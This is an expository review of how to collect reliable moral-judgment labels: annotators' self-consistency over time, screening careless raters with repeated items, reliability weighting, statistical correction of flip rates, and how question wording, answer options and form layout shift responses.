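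Asking a second person helps more than asking the same person again. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) found that the average of many guesses from one person was hardly ever better than the average of two guesses from different people. In the formula, endless repeats leave an error variance of σ²(person), while two people leave (σ²(person) + σ²(occasion))/2. Two people do at least as well only if the person variance is at least as large as the occasion variance, so the table with both set to 1 is fairly realistic for such guesses.

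The gain from repeats also disappears if answers stop varying. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, had people estimate how many asterisks had appeared on a screen. Averaging a person's own estimates helped beginners. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were more accurate and gave nearly the same estimate every time, so averaging their own estimates no longer helped, although averaging them with other people's did. Similarly, raters making moral judgments about the easy kidney pairs gave the same answer 99% of the time, so a repeat could add almost nothing.

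These experiments all used factual quantities with known answers, not moral questions. The researchers also told people to make a *different* second guess. According to *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Herzog and Hertwig went further and told people to assume that their first estimate was off the mark and to think of reasons why. A moral rater given that instruction might reverse her verdict just to comply. Simply repeating the question without notice should produce less variation and so a smaller gain.

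Testing whether averaging improves moral labels requires something to score the average against. One option is to take the majority of a rater's answers from a few sessions and check whether it predicts her answers in the other sessions better than a single answer does. The kidney study with ten sessions has suitable data. Until someone runs that test, the case for averaging a person's moral answers rests on the evidence that most of their instability is occasion noise, and on the arithmetic of how averaging reduces such noise.

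### How long to wait

The formula assumes that a rater's answers are independent. A rater who remembers her earlier answer may repeat it, and the researcher has then paid twice for one label. If raters do this with probability r and otherwise answer afresh, the occasion variance that remains after two answers is (1 + r)/2 times the original, instead of half. With both variances at 1 and r = 0.5, asking one rater twice leaves a total variance of 1.75 instead of 1.5. Memory also makes raters look more consistent than they are. If they would contradict themselves 19% of the time when answering afresh, the researcher would see contradictions less than 10% of the time at r = 0.5.

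Two labeling studies varied the time between the first and second labeling. In one, *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2010) had annotators link the words of Chinese sentences to their English translations, then link the same texts again later. The annotators' agreement with their own earlier links, on a score that counts both missing and extra links, was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month. Disagreement roughly tripled between one week and a month, though Li and colleagues do not say how much text they compared.

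*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) used much shorter gaps. Annotators rated how positive or negative thousands of words and phrases were, and rated 180 of them twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. Inconsistency grew with the gap here too. For 12 of the 90 repeated phrases, the two ratings differed by two points or more on average.

Either fading memory or a slow drift in annotators' standards could explain both results. If memory is the cause, inconsistency should level off once people have forgotten their earlier answers, whereas drift should keep adding to it. Neither study ran long enough to show which happens. The moral evidence leans towards levelling off, since the sacrificial dilemmas produced about as many reversals in a week as general moral statements did in two and a half years, but the comparison is loose.

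In practice, most researchers do not wait before asking a rater again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of those gave too little information to work out the interval between labels, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. For their own experiment they chose two weeks, partly because of the two studies above. With that gap, only 16 of the 30 raters who started finished both rounds.

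Raters probably remember a story about poisonous gas and five trapped workers more easily than a word alignment, so moral cases may need a longer gap between labelings or small changes that make them harder to recognize. Changes like those in the stability studies, such as new names, allow a shorter gap and so fewer dropouts, but the researcher has to be sure that they have no bearing on the verdict.

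### Judging one's own reasons a month later

Asking a rater the same question again can show that she contradicted herself, but not which answer was the mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a second round that asks about the original answer directly. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. The 500 examples came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so several labels might be reasonable.

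In round one, four annotators gave each example one or more labels and wrote a sentence explaining each, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. In round two, at least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each example, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it approved their own explanation in round two.

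One text says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the text does not settle the matter, since it gives only the low end. Another chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents. A month later she rejected her own reasoning, so the label counts as an error. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a majority of them would have kept it.

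Annotators approved 88.6% of their own pairs, and at least two of the other three approved 82.8% of all pairs. After the self-check, 188 of the 500 examples had lost at least one label, but an average of 1.5 labels per example remained. The procedure can therefore remove slips while keeping reasonable disagreement, which neither a majority vote nor a soft label can do. However, each annotator spent about 26 hours on round one and 15 on round two, and the total time spent on round two would have been enough for two more people to complete round one.

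Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that whether errors varied more between examples or between annotators depended on how error was defined. When they counted departures from the annotators' consensus, the variance between examples was 0.55 (on a log-odds scale) and the variance between annotators was 0.09. When they counted labels that annotators later rejected themselves, the variance between examples was close to zero and the variance between annotators was 1.41, meaning that some annotators were much more likely than others to reject their own labels. With four annotators these figures are rough, but they suggest that a self-check partly measures how strict annotators are with themselves.

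The annotators also saw everyone else's explanations before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds because of a colleague's argument. That might be welcome if moral labels are meant to record considered views. But approving an old reason is easier than reaching the same verdict again. A rater may agree that "she had money to spare" is a sensible reason to call the refusal wrong, yet call the refusal acceptable when asked again. So the 88.6% doesn't measure how stable the verdicts are. A hospital that wants the doctor's settled choice would have to show her the two patients again before showing her what she wrote last time.

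## Repeated items as a test of raters

When a rater condemns an act one day and excuses it another, either the case is hard or she was not reading carefully. To detect careless raters, some researchers repeat a few cases without telling the rater, then drop or discount her labels if she contradicts herself too often. This screen requires few extra labels, but it only works with cases that a careful rater would judge the same way twice, and most of the cases that moral datasets most need are not like that.

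### Building a screen

A small study by Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used the usual checks on its raters. Eight annotators each rated 33 or 34 ordinary pairs of AI-written answers to the same question, scoring their similarity on a five-point scale. The researchers repeated three of those pairs, chosen to cover different levels of similarity, after at least 12 other items and with left and right swapped. They also added two pairs of identical texts, for which the only sensible rating was 5. The annotators rated overall similarity on one day, then meaning and form separately on the next.

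The annotators gave the same rating on 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and they never moved by more than one point. They gave the identical pairs a 5 in 46 of 48 ratings and a 4 in the other two. Someone choosing at random on a five-point scale would land within a point of their first rating 52% of the time, and on three repeats in a row only 14% of the time. So these annotators were almost certainly paying attention.

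In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues used repeated items to help decide which raters to exclude. They asked 145 people to each rate the beauty of about 650 artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos on a seven-point scale, with twelve items in each category appearing twice. They averaged the difference between each rater's first and second ratings, and flagged anyone whose average was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean in any category. They also flagged people who gave nearly everything the same rating or answered more than a fifth of the items too quickly. They excluded 16 people in total.

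The remaining raters changed their ratings of repeated items by 0.71 to 0.80 points on average. Someone clicking at random would change them by about 2.3 points, which would be easy to spot. Someone who always clicked 4 would show no change, so the researchers needed the check for constant ratings to catch this.

A threshold relative to the group also depends on how careful the rest of the group is. If a third of the raters clicked at random, they would raise the mean and the standard deviation, and the threshold would rise to around 3.3 points. Nearly all of the random clickers would then pass. A fixed threshold avoids this, but setting one requires knowing how often careful people contradict themselves.

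### Why the options should change places

Suppose a rater always picks the patient on the left. If the repeated question has the same layout as the original, she matches her earlier answer every time and passes any screen. If the researcher swaps left and right in every repeat, she contradicts herself every time. If the layout is random each time, as in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, she contradicts herself half the time and looks like a rater who answers at random. A deliberate swap is therefore better for screening than a random layout.

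In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) recommend the swap for conjoint surveys, which resemble the kidney task. People in these surveys choose between two profiles, such as two political candidates, whose features vary at random. The researchers repeat the first choice at the end with the profiles exchanged, so that people can't appear consistent just by remembering which side they clicked or by favouring one side. In three experiments, the swap only slightly changed how often people chose the same profile both times. In a separate survey, 134 people explained how they had decided on the repeated question, and the researchers report that none mentioned having seen the pair before.

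When a yes/no question is about a single act, the researcher can swap the answer buttons instead of the left and right profiles. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, shuffled the order of "hateful" and "not hateful". Swapping the buttons exposes a rater who always clicks the top one, but not a rater who always clicks "wrong". To find the second kind of rater, the researcher needs cases that a careful person would call "not wrong".

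### Attention checks and known answers

Researchers have two common alternatives. One is an instruction hidden in the survey, such as a request to tick both "every day" and "never" in a question about watching the news. The other is a case whose answer the researcher thinks nobody could dispute. Each of the three checks misses different people:

| Rater | Repeated case, options swapped | Instruction to pick a given answer | Case with a known answer |
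| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks at random between two options | Contradicts herself half the time | Fails half the time | Fails half the time |
| Always clicks the first option | Contradicts herself every time | Fails unless that option comes first | Fails unless the known answer comes first |
| Always answers "wrong" | Passes | Fails unless told to answer "wrong" | Fails if the known answer is "not wrong" |
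| Careful, with a firm minority view | Passes | Passes | May fail |
| Careful but torn | Sometimes fails | Passes | Passes if the case is clear to her |

The fourth row gives the main reason to use repeats for moral questions. A repeated case lets the researcher check a rater without deciding which answer is right. Suppose the researcher instead used eating a ham sandwich as a check, with "acceptable" as the correct answer. A rater who believes that killing animals for food is wrong would fail, even though she has thought about her answer and would give it again next month.

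Failing an attention check is a poor predictor of whether people contradict themselves. Among 205 online workers who faced the same choices twice, a week apart, Clayton and colleagues found that those who had passed a check repeated 81% of their choices, compared with 69% for those who had failed. But in another survey, those who failed were slightly more consistent, 66% against 61%. Across the six comparisons in their appendix, those who failed were less consistent in three and more consistent in three, though two of the latter involved only 25 inattentive people. Asking people at the end whether they ever give joking or insincere answers predicted consistency better. In a survey of 594 people, those who answered "never" repeated 79% of their choices, and the rest repeated 67%.

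Attentive people also contradict themselves, often on a fifth or more of their choices, so a screen that treats every contradiction as carelessness will exclude some of them.

### How often a screen is wrong

Suppose a careful rater picks her usual answer with probability s on each occasion, independently. Her two answers match if both are her usual one or both are the other one:

P(match) = s² + (1 − s)²

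In the stability studies, s is about 0.86 for controversial kidney choices and 0.99 for clear ones. A rater's two answers to a repeated item would then match 75.9% of the time on the controversial choices and 98.0% on the clear ones. A rater who clicks at random has s = 0.5 and matches half the time.

Now show each rater three cases twice and exclude anyone with at least two mismatches. If d is the probability of a mismatch, the probability of exclusion is

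3d²(1 − d) + d³

For the careful rater on controversial cases, d = 0.241 and the result is 14.6%. On clear cases, d = 0.0198 and the result is 0.12%. The random clicker has d = 0.5, so the screen excludes her exactly half the time. The same reasoning with six repeated cases gives the other rows:

| Screen | Careful rater, controversial cases | Careful rater, clear cases | Random clicker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
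| 3 pairs, exclude after 2 mismatches | 15% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 6 pairs, exclude after 2 mismatches | 44% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 6 pairs, exclude after 3 mismatches | 16% | under 0.1% | 66% |
| 6 pairs, exclude after 4 mismatches | 3% | under 0.1% | 34% |

No row is satisfactory for controversial cases. Doubling the number of pairs and allowing one more mismatch raises the detection rate for random clickers from 50% to only 66%, while a careful rater's risk of exclusion stays about the same. Six pairs with a limit of two mismatches already work well for clear cases, and twelve pairs with a limit of three would exclude 98% of random clickers and about 0.15% of careful raters.

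These percentages understate the problem because most raters are careful. If one rater in ten clicks at random, the three-pair screen on controversial cases excludes 13 careful raters for every 5 random clickers, so 72% of those excluded are careful. On clear cases, the same screen brings that share down to about 2%.

Careless raters usually still read some of the questions. A rater who reads half of them and guesses on the rest mismatches on 38% of clear repeats. The three-pair screen excludes her 32% of the time, and the six-pair screen that excludes raters with two or more mismatches does so 73% of the time. More pairs therefore help even when all the cases are clear.

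### Which cases to repeat

A screen should use cases on which a careful rater's own answer hardly varies. Such cases are easy to find by looking for near-unanimity in a pilot study. If 99% of people give the same answer, the researcher can treat that answer as known and score each response against it, instead of checking whether a rater's two responses match. On a case with two possible answers, shown twice, a random clicker gives the unusual answer at least once 75% of the time but gives two different answers only 50% of the time. A careful rater fails each test about 2% of the time. Scoring against the common answer is therefore the stronger test, as long as people with firm minority views on that case are rare enough to ignore.

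Matching is the better rule when people disagree but each person is firm. For example, when Clayton and colleagues asked Americans the same questions a week apart, 97.4% gave the same party preference both times, although the country is split on it. Choices between fictional candidates matched only 79.5% of the time.

Moral cases of this kind seem harder to find. In the kidney study, average stability was below 90% on every pair that really split opinion. In the hate-speech study by Abercrombie and colleagues, raters tended to contradict themselves on the same texts where they contradicted each other, and the two kinds of agreement had a correlation of 0.62. A researcher who picks repeats at random from contested moral cases will therefore mostly measure how hard those cases are.

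### Two experiments with disputed texts

In the 2025 experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, screening raters for consistency would have done little to separate them. The same 16 raters judged the offensive texts and also 50 disputed texts on each of three other questions: whether a text was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to anything. Across the four tasks, they repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, and individuals ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%.

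Random clicking would have produced about 42%, since two of the tasks had two options and two had three. So nobody was clicking at random, perhaps because the researchers had admitted only workers with a perfect approval record. The differences between the 16 raters are barely larger than chance would produce. If all of them had a true rate of 74.2%, their scores over 200 texts would still vary with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the observed figure was 4.3. Roughly half of the variance could be chance, so excluding the worst three or four raters would have meant choosing them largely at random.

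Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use repeats for something more ambitious, which was to find out *why* raters disagree. Their reliability-stability matrix sorts texts by how often raters contradict each other and how often they contradict themselves. The percentages are the share of the 200 texts that landed in each cell:

| | Raters mostly agree with each other | Raters often disagree with each other |
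| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters mostly agree with themselves | Straightforward text, good data (40%) | Subjective text, several valid views (14.5%) |
| Raters often contradict themselves | Systematic errors or a change in values (9%) | Ambiguous or difficult text, or poor work (36.5%) |

This would be useful for moral data because it would separate real moral disagreement from confusing descriptions. To test it, two researchers read all the texts and labeled each one straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, resolving their disagreements with a third researcher. If the matrix were right, the three groups of texts should have differed in both kinds of agreement. The differences were small and not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

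That result does not refute the matrix, because the labels used to test it were unreliable. The two researchers' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.26 for offensiveness, 0.47 for sentences that follow from each other, and as low as 0.02 for referring expressions. Many texts could also easily have been placed in a neighbouring cell, because a text's self-agreement has a standard error of about 11 points with 16 raters.

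A text should land in the bottom-left cell only by chance, through the choice of cut-off, or because many people changed their minds together. If people's tendencies don't change between rounds, they can't on average contradict themselves more often than each other, because their own wavering also shows up in their disagreements with others. Abercrombie and colleagues expected the cell to be nearly empty. For now, a researcher who finds that raters waver on a moral case can't use the matrix to learn why.

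Abercrombie and colleagues' 2023 hate-speech study found much larger differences between people. Bilingual raters labeled about a hundred texts as hateful or not, then labeled them again at least two weeks later, sometimes in the other language. Of the 28 who finished, 22 gave the expected answer to every attention check. Those 22 repeated their own answer 74.5% of the time on average, but individuals ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Including the other six raters gave similar figures.

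A rater who matches her own earlier labels only 20% of the time cannot simply have been guessing, because random clicking would produce a match about 50% of the time. She may have called most of the texts hateful in one round and very few in the other. The attention checks were clear examples of hate speech, so a rater who answered "hateful" to everything could have passed them. Including a few plainly harmless texts in the checks would have caught such raters. The change of language does not seem to explain low self-agreement, since raters were slightly more consistent across languages (76.9%) than within one (72.3%).

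### Weighting raters instead of excluding them

Exclusion needs a cut-off, and raters just above it count fully while raters just below it count for nothing. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, use a gradual alternative called EffiARA. They give each rater a score

reliability = λ × (agreement with herself) + (1 − λ) × (average agreement with others)

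where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much self-agreement counts. They then rescale the scores to average 1, and can repeat the calculation so that agreement with reliable colleagues counts for more. During training, the model's error on each example is multiplied by the reliability of whoever labeled it, so mistakes on a careful rater's labels cost the model more.

Their six raters, all computer science students, judged whether posts on X repeated known misinformation about the war in Ukraine, debunked it, or did neither. Each rater relabeled 120 posts after a two-week break. With λ = 0.5, the scores ran from 0.937 to 1.108, so the most reliable rater's labels counted only 18% more than the least reliable rater's.

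Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*, report that weighting by the reliability scores raised one classifier's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts all three categories equally, from 0.691 to 0.740. This gain is large for such similar weights and may be partly luck, because only 29 of the 556 test posts were debunks and they determine a third of the measure. Scores based on self-agreement alone also helped. Two raters had confidently agreed on all the test posts, so the experiment can't show whether weighting helps on contested cases.

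The second half of the formula, which rewards agreement with other raters, is a problem for moral labels. A rater with an unusual but settled view agrees with herself and disagrees with others, so any λ below 1 reduces her influence. The same issue affects a second project that Cook and colleagues describe, on how Chinese news stories frame events. Replacing the lowest-scoring rater with a high-scoring one raised average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.396 to 0.465. Because the score includes agreement with others, this replacement would tend to raise alpha whether or not the original rater's labels were worse. A researcher who wants to capture the spread of moral views should weight raters by self-agreement alone.

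Even then, the weights need many repeats. A rater's self-agreement has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 120 repeated posts but about 25 points with three, and weights based on three repeats would be mostly noise. Measuring reliability also reduces the number of different posts that a given number of labels can cover. EffiARA's design, which has two people label a third of the posts in addition to the repeats, covered 2,160 different posts with 3,600 labels, 40% fewer than if each post had been labeled once.

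### Correcting the totals

If the researcher only needs to know how many people hold each view, there is no need to judge individuals at all. Clayton and colleagues keep everyone who passes an attention check and correct the totals for flipped answers, with the same calculation that recovered the 80% who favour patient A from a one-shot survey. If IRR (intra-respondent reliability) is the share of repeated choices that match, the probability τ that a person reports the opposite of her settled preference is

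τ = (1 − √(2·IRR − 1)) / 2

If IRR is 0.75, τ is 0.146, so about 15% of the recorded choices are flipped. An IRR of 0.75 is typical, since Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies with new respondents and found IRRs between 73.0% and 80.7%. The corrected share for an option is, as before, (observed share − τ)/(1 − 2τ). Dividing a difference between two shares by 1 − 2τ corrects it, which makes it 41% larger at an IRR of 0.75.

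One repeated question per person is enough for this, because the researcher only needs the average flip rate. With 1,000 respondents, one repeat each estimates the IRR with a standard error of about 1.4 points. One repeat would not work for screening out careless respondents, since half of the random clickers would pass it.

The correction matters most when researchers compare groups. In a survey on choosing between news articles, Clayton and colleagues found an IRR of 66% among people aged 18 to 24 and 86% among those over 55. Suppose that 80% of both groups would favour patient A on reflection. With the flip rates implied by those IRRs, a survey that asked only once would find 67% among the young and 75% among the old, and the researcher would report a generation gap that doesn't exist. When Clayton and colleagues corrected nearly 1,900 differences between groups in the effects of profile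 features, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction.

It is less clear that the correction can be applied case by case to a moral dataset. Clayton and colleagues looked for combinations of features that made people less consistent and concluded that the differences were too small to matter. But answers to the kidney pairs were 99% stable on easy pairs and 86% on hard ones, which suggests that the differences can matter. If half of a dataset were clear cases with a flip rate of 1% and half were controversial cases with a rate of 14%, pooling them would give an IRR of 87% and a flip rate (τ) of 7%. On a clear case where 95% of people actually favour one answer, the pooled correction would produce a share of 101%. On a controversial case where 80% do, it would give 75%. Researchers should therefore estimate the flip rate separately for clear and controversial cases.

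The correction is also less reliable in small samples, because dividing by 1 − 2τ magnifies sampling error. At an IRR of 0.75, it doubles the variance. At that IRR, if the true share is 80%, the corrected figure is closer to the truth on average than the uncorrected one only when a case has about 27 or more raters. Most moral datasets have far fewer labels per case, so the correction suits totals over many cases better than a single case's soft label. It also doesn't change individual labels, because nobody knows which 15% are flipped.

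### Honest raters who are torn

All of these methods risk treating indecision as a defect. A rater who can see both sides of a hard case may answer differently on two occasions because she is undecided, and her answers reflect that accurately. If 20% of a population are torn and the rest are firm, a three-pair screen on the disputed cases removes half of the torn raters and almost nobody else. The torn share falls from 20% to 11%, so the dataset makes the public look more decided than it is. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a paper on how spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels, notes that genuine annotators can look like spammers, for example by failing an attention check for an innocent reason.

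The three-pair screen would exclude 27% of the youngest raters and 5% of the oldest if every member of an age group had that group's average consistency in the news survey. A moral dataset built this way would under-represent young people, and its published agreement figures would look better as a result.

Researchers can answer most of this objection by screening only on clear cases. A person who cannot decide between two similar patients can still easily judge a transplant that would shorten a patient's life, and on cases like that the three-pair screen excludes about one careful rater in a thousand. Researchers would still have to decide which cases are clear, since a case that is obvious to most raters may be a dilemma for members of a small religious group. Pilot data from each group they care about would help. The screen would also miss someone who reads the short, easy cases and skims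 the long, hard ones.

Another reply is to keep all the raters and model their disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that tries to separate spam from systematic differences between groups of raters. In simulations where any rater could produce spam, the model mostly separated the two. It was less accurate when groups disagreed almost always or almost never, and some items had too few minority raters to distinguish meaningful disagreement from spam. A dataset with three or five raters per case will often have at most one minority rater on a case.

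Correcting the totals keeps torn raters in the data but may misdescribe them. Clayton and colleagues consider people who lean 60% towards one candidate and therefore choose that candidate 60% of the time. The correction still works arithmetically, but it counts each of these people as a supporter of the candidate they lean towards. This is fine for predicting a forced choice but wrong for a dataset meant to record moral uncertainty, where the researcher should keep both of a rater's answers as they are.

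## Asking about the same case in several formats

A rater who is torn about a case may condemn the act when asked "Was this wrong?" and excuse it when asked "Was this acceptable?" Repeating the question or adding raters doesn't remove this bias if everyone answers the same question. Adding a second format can remove it if the biases of the two formats cancel out.

### How two wordings can cancel a bias

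Suppose 60% of a population think the woman in the park did wrong and 40% think her refusal was acceptable. Suppose also that people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which raises agreement with any statement by ten points. Then 70% agree with "this was wrong" and 50% agree with "this was acceptable". A researcher who used only the first statement would report that 70% condemn the refusal, and one who used only the second would report 50%. Averaging the two figures gives the correct 60%.

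The researcher does not need more raters for this. She can show each statement to half of the raters she already has. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of the estimated share, in percentage points:

| Raters | All see "this was wrong" | Half see each statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18 | 15 |
| 100 | 11 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.5 |

With ten raters per case, chance causes most of the error, and a second wording helps only a little. But wording bias shifts the labels in the same direction in every case, while chance errors go both ways, so a model trained on thousands of cases would learn the bias even if each case had only a few raters.

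The cancellation works only if the tendency to agree is equally strong for both statements. If agreeing adds a points to one and b points to the other, the average is off by (a − b)/2. With ten points for "wrong" and four for "acceptable", the researcher would get 63% instead of 60%.

Some raters may agree with any statement. If one in five does so and everyone else answers honestly, agreement rates of 70% and 50% would come from a population in which 62.5% really condemn the refusal, since 0.8 × 62.5 + 20 = 70 and 0.8 × 37.5 + 20 = 50. The average would still be 60%, which is now too low, because people who agree with everything count half for each side and pull it towards 50%. If each rater sees only one statement, the researcher can see that the two rates add up to 120% but can't tell which explanation is true. If the same raters answer both, she can look for people who agreed with both.

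If a dataset uses only one wording and that wording misleads people about a particular case, the case will seem harder than it is. A model that splits labeling error by source, like that of Chew and colleagues, will attribute the error to the case instead of the wording.

### Changing the moral word

Researchers ask whether acts are wrong, forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy, often without explaining the choice. In 2010, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether the choice matters. Online participants each judged 15 short stories using one of the four adjectives, and half of them saw "morally" before it. People called an act wrong or inappropriate more readily than forbidden or blameworthy, and they rated disgusting acts as more acceptable when the question included "morally". The effects were small, and O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately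 compare studies that use different words.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, collected judgments of three sacrificial dilemmas from 660 people using seven different moral terms, and found that the terms are not interchangeable. This conclusion is less reassuring than the previous one, but the two are compatible for the purpose of building a dataset. A five-point drop in condemnation doesn't change the majority vote on a case that 90% of people condemn, but it reverses the vote on a case that 52% condemn.

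A useful test of whether to average answers from two formats is whether a careful, consistent person would have to give matching answers. If "acceptable" means "not wrong", someone who thinks the woman in the park did wrong cannot consistently call her refusal acceptable, so any gap between those answers is a bias and averaging makes sense. But the same person can consistently say that the refusal was wrong and that nothing forbade it. An average of "wrong" and "forbidden" would therefore mix two targets and measure neither.

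Opposite words can also bias answers by different amounts. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Survey researchers have found that people are reluctant to forbid things but willing to not allow them. A tendency to agree would have the opposite effect, so the harshness of "forbid" must outweigh it. If all of the bias comes from "forbid" and people answer the "allow" question accurately, averaging the two answers removes only half of the error.

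### Adding an option to treat people equally

The answer options can affect responses far more than the choice of moral word. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people about whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. Each scenario offered two outcomes, and the results suggested that people wanted cars to favour women over men, the young over the old and high-status people over low-status people.

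In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the question format had produced some of these preferences. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain general questions, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. A random half saw only those two options, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

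Participants were randomly assigned a version, so the two groups should have had similar views. Only 2.1% of those with three options favoured either sex, so about 86 of the 87.7 percentage points in the forced choice must come from people who would have chosen equal treatment if offered it. The forced choice recorded which way they lean when they have to pick someone, but not how much the lean matters to them, and they apparently did not want cars to act on it.

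In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended their Moral Machine. They pointed out that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not the third, which makes equal treatment more attractive. Bigman and Gray had already tried a different third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues noted that for half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 points lower with this wording. Part of the drop may come from the participants, though, since Bigman and Gray had recruited them through a different website and only in the United States. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status.

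Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data in a third format. After 13 decisions, users of the Moral Machine could set a slider for each preference, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, the slider positions also showed strong preferences for saving more lives and younger lives, and the most common position for men against women was the midpoint. The slider positions clearly contradicted the earlier choices only for social status. This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own decisions. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, but for at least one of the nine preferences about two-thirds of users left the slider where it was. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they included only users who had moved a given slider, but those users had also seen its starting position.

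In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replaced the word "equally" with three rules a self-driving car could follow when it must kill someone, all of which ignore who the victims are: staying on course, choosing at random, and alternating between the groups. All 102 participants judged all three rules in dilemmas about age, gender and status, in random order. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random, and 61% when it meant alternating.

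For the choice between a child and an elderly person, 41% chose the impartial option, compared with 77% and 61% in Bigman and Gray's two experiments. Averaging these three numbers into a single "preference for equality between young and old" would be a mistake because the wordings describe different policies. A person can consistently want a car to ignore age and still object to one that kills children and old people in turn.

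The same test applies to forced choices. Someone can, without contradiction, prefer equal treatment and lean towards saving women if she must choose. A researcher who wants to know both should ask both questions and store the answers separately. In the kidney studies, an "equal" option would let indifferent raters say so, but it would also let raters who don't want to think avoid the choice. Kern and colleagues note that survey respondents often settle for an answer that is good enough, and many may settle for "equal".

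### Ratings against comparisons

Participants in the Moral Machine compared outcomes, while most examples in moral datasets call for a verdict on one act. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the two formats produce consistent judgments, using 500 pairs of answers written by a language model. Thirteen online workers rated single answers from 1 to 7 for qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness, and 13 other workers saw both answers and chose the better one or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of those judgments.

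The ratings and the comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs. For another 45%, one format gave a winner and the other gave a tie, and for 14.2%, the two formats gave opposite winners. Given how often each result occurred in each format, about 33% of pairs would have matched by chance.

Much of this apparent effect of format may be ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one worker's comparison matched the majority of three others, counting a full match as 1 and a tie against a preference as a half, and got 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 63.1%, so the two formats agreed about as well as different people using one format. Format probably still has some effect, because combined judgments of three workers should match each other better than one worker matches three. A cleaner test would have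 used the disagreement between two separate groups of workers answering in the same format as the baseline.

The format of a test can also change how much better one training method looks than another. Bansal and colleagues trained one system on AI-generated ratings and another on AI-generated comparisons, each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then asked people whether the chosen answers beat those of a reference model. When people compared answers directly, the system trained on comparisons gained 11.2 percentage points over picking at random, and the system trained on ratings gained 5.3. When people rated each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

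### Screens and question order

The layout of a form can change the answers. Kern and colleagues had 917 online workers judge whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five versions of the form. In every version, three workers labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

| Version of the form | Called hate speech | Called offensive |
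| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen, select all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen, which needs the fewest clicks, produced the fewest labels of hate speech and of offensive language. Workers who went through their tweets once for each question labeled fewer of them offensive when that question came second, and Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may be the cause. They also describe an earlier experiment with a larger order effect, in which 46.6% of tweets counted as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language.

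Across the five versions, the share of tweets labeled offensive has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the share labeled hate speech has one of 2.7. These are the same uncertainties we would get from independent random samples of about 220 and 290 labels, respectively. Kern and colleagues collected about 9,000 labels per version, so a researcher who used only one version would get a very precise estimate with an error of perhaps three points, which more labels from that version would not reveal.

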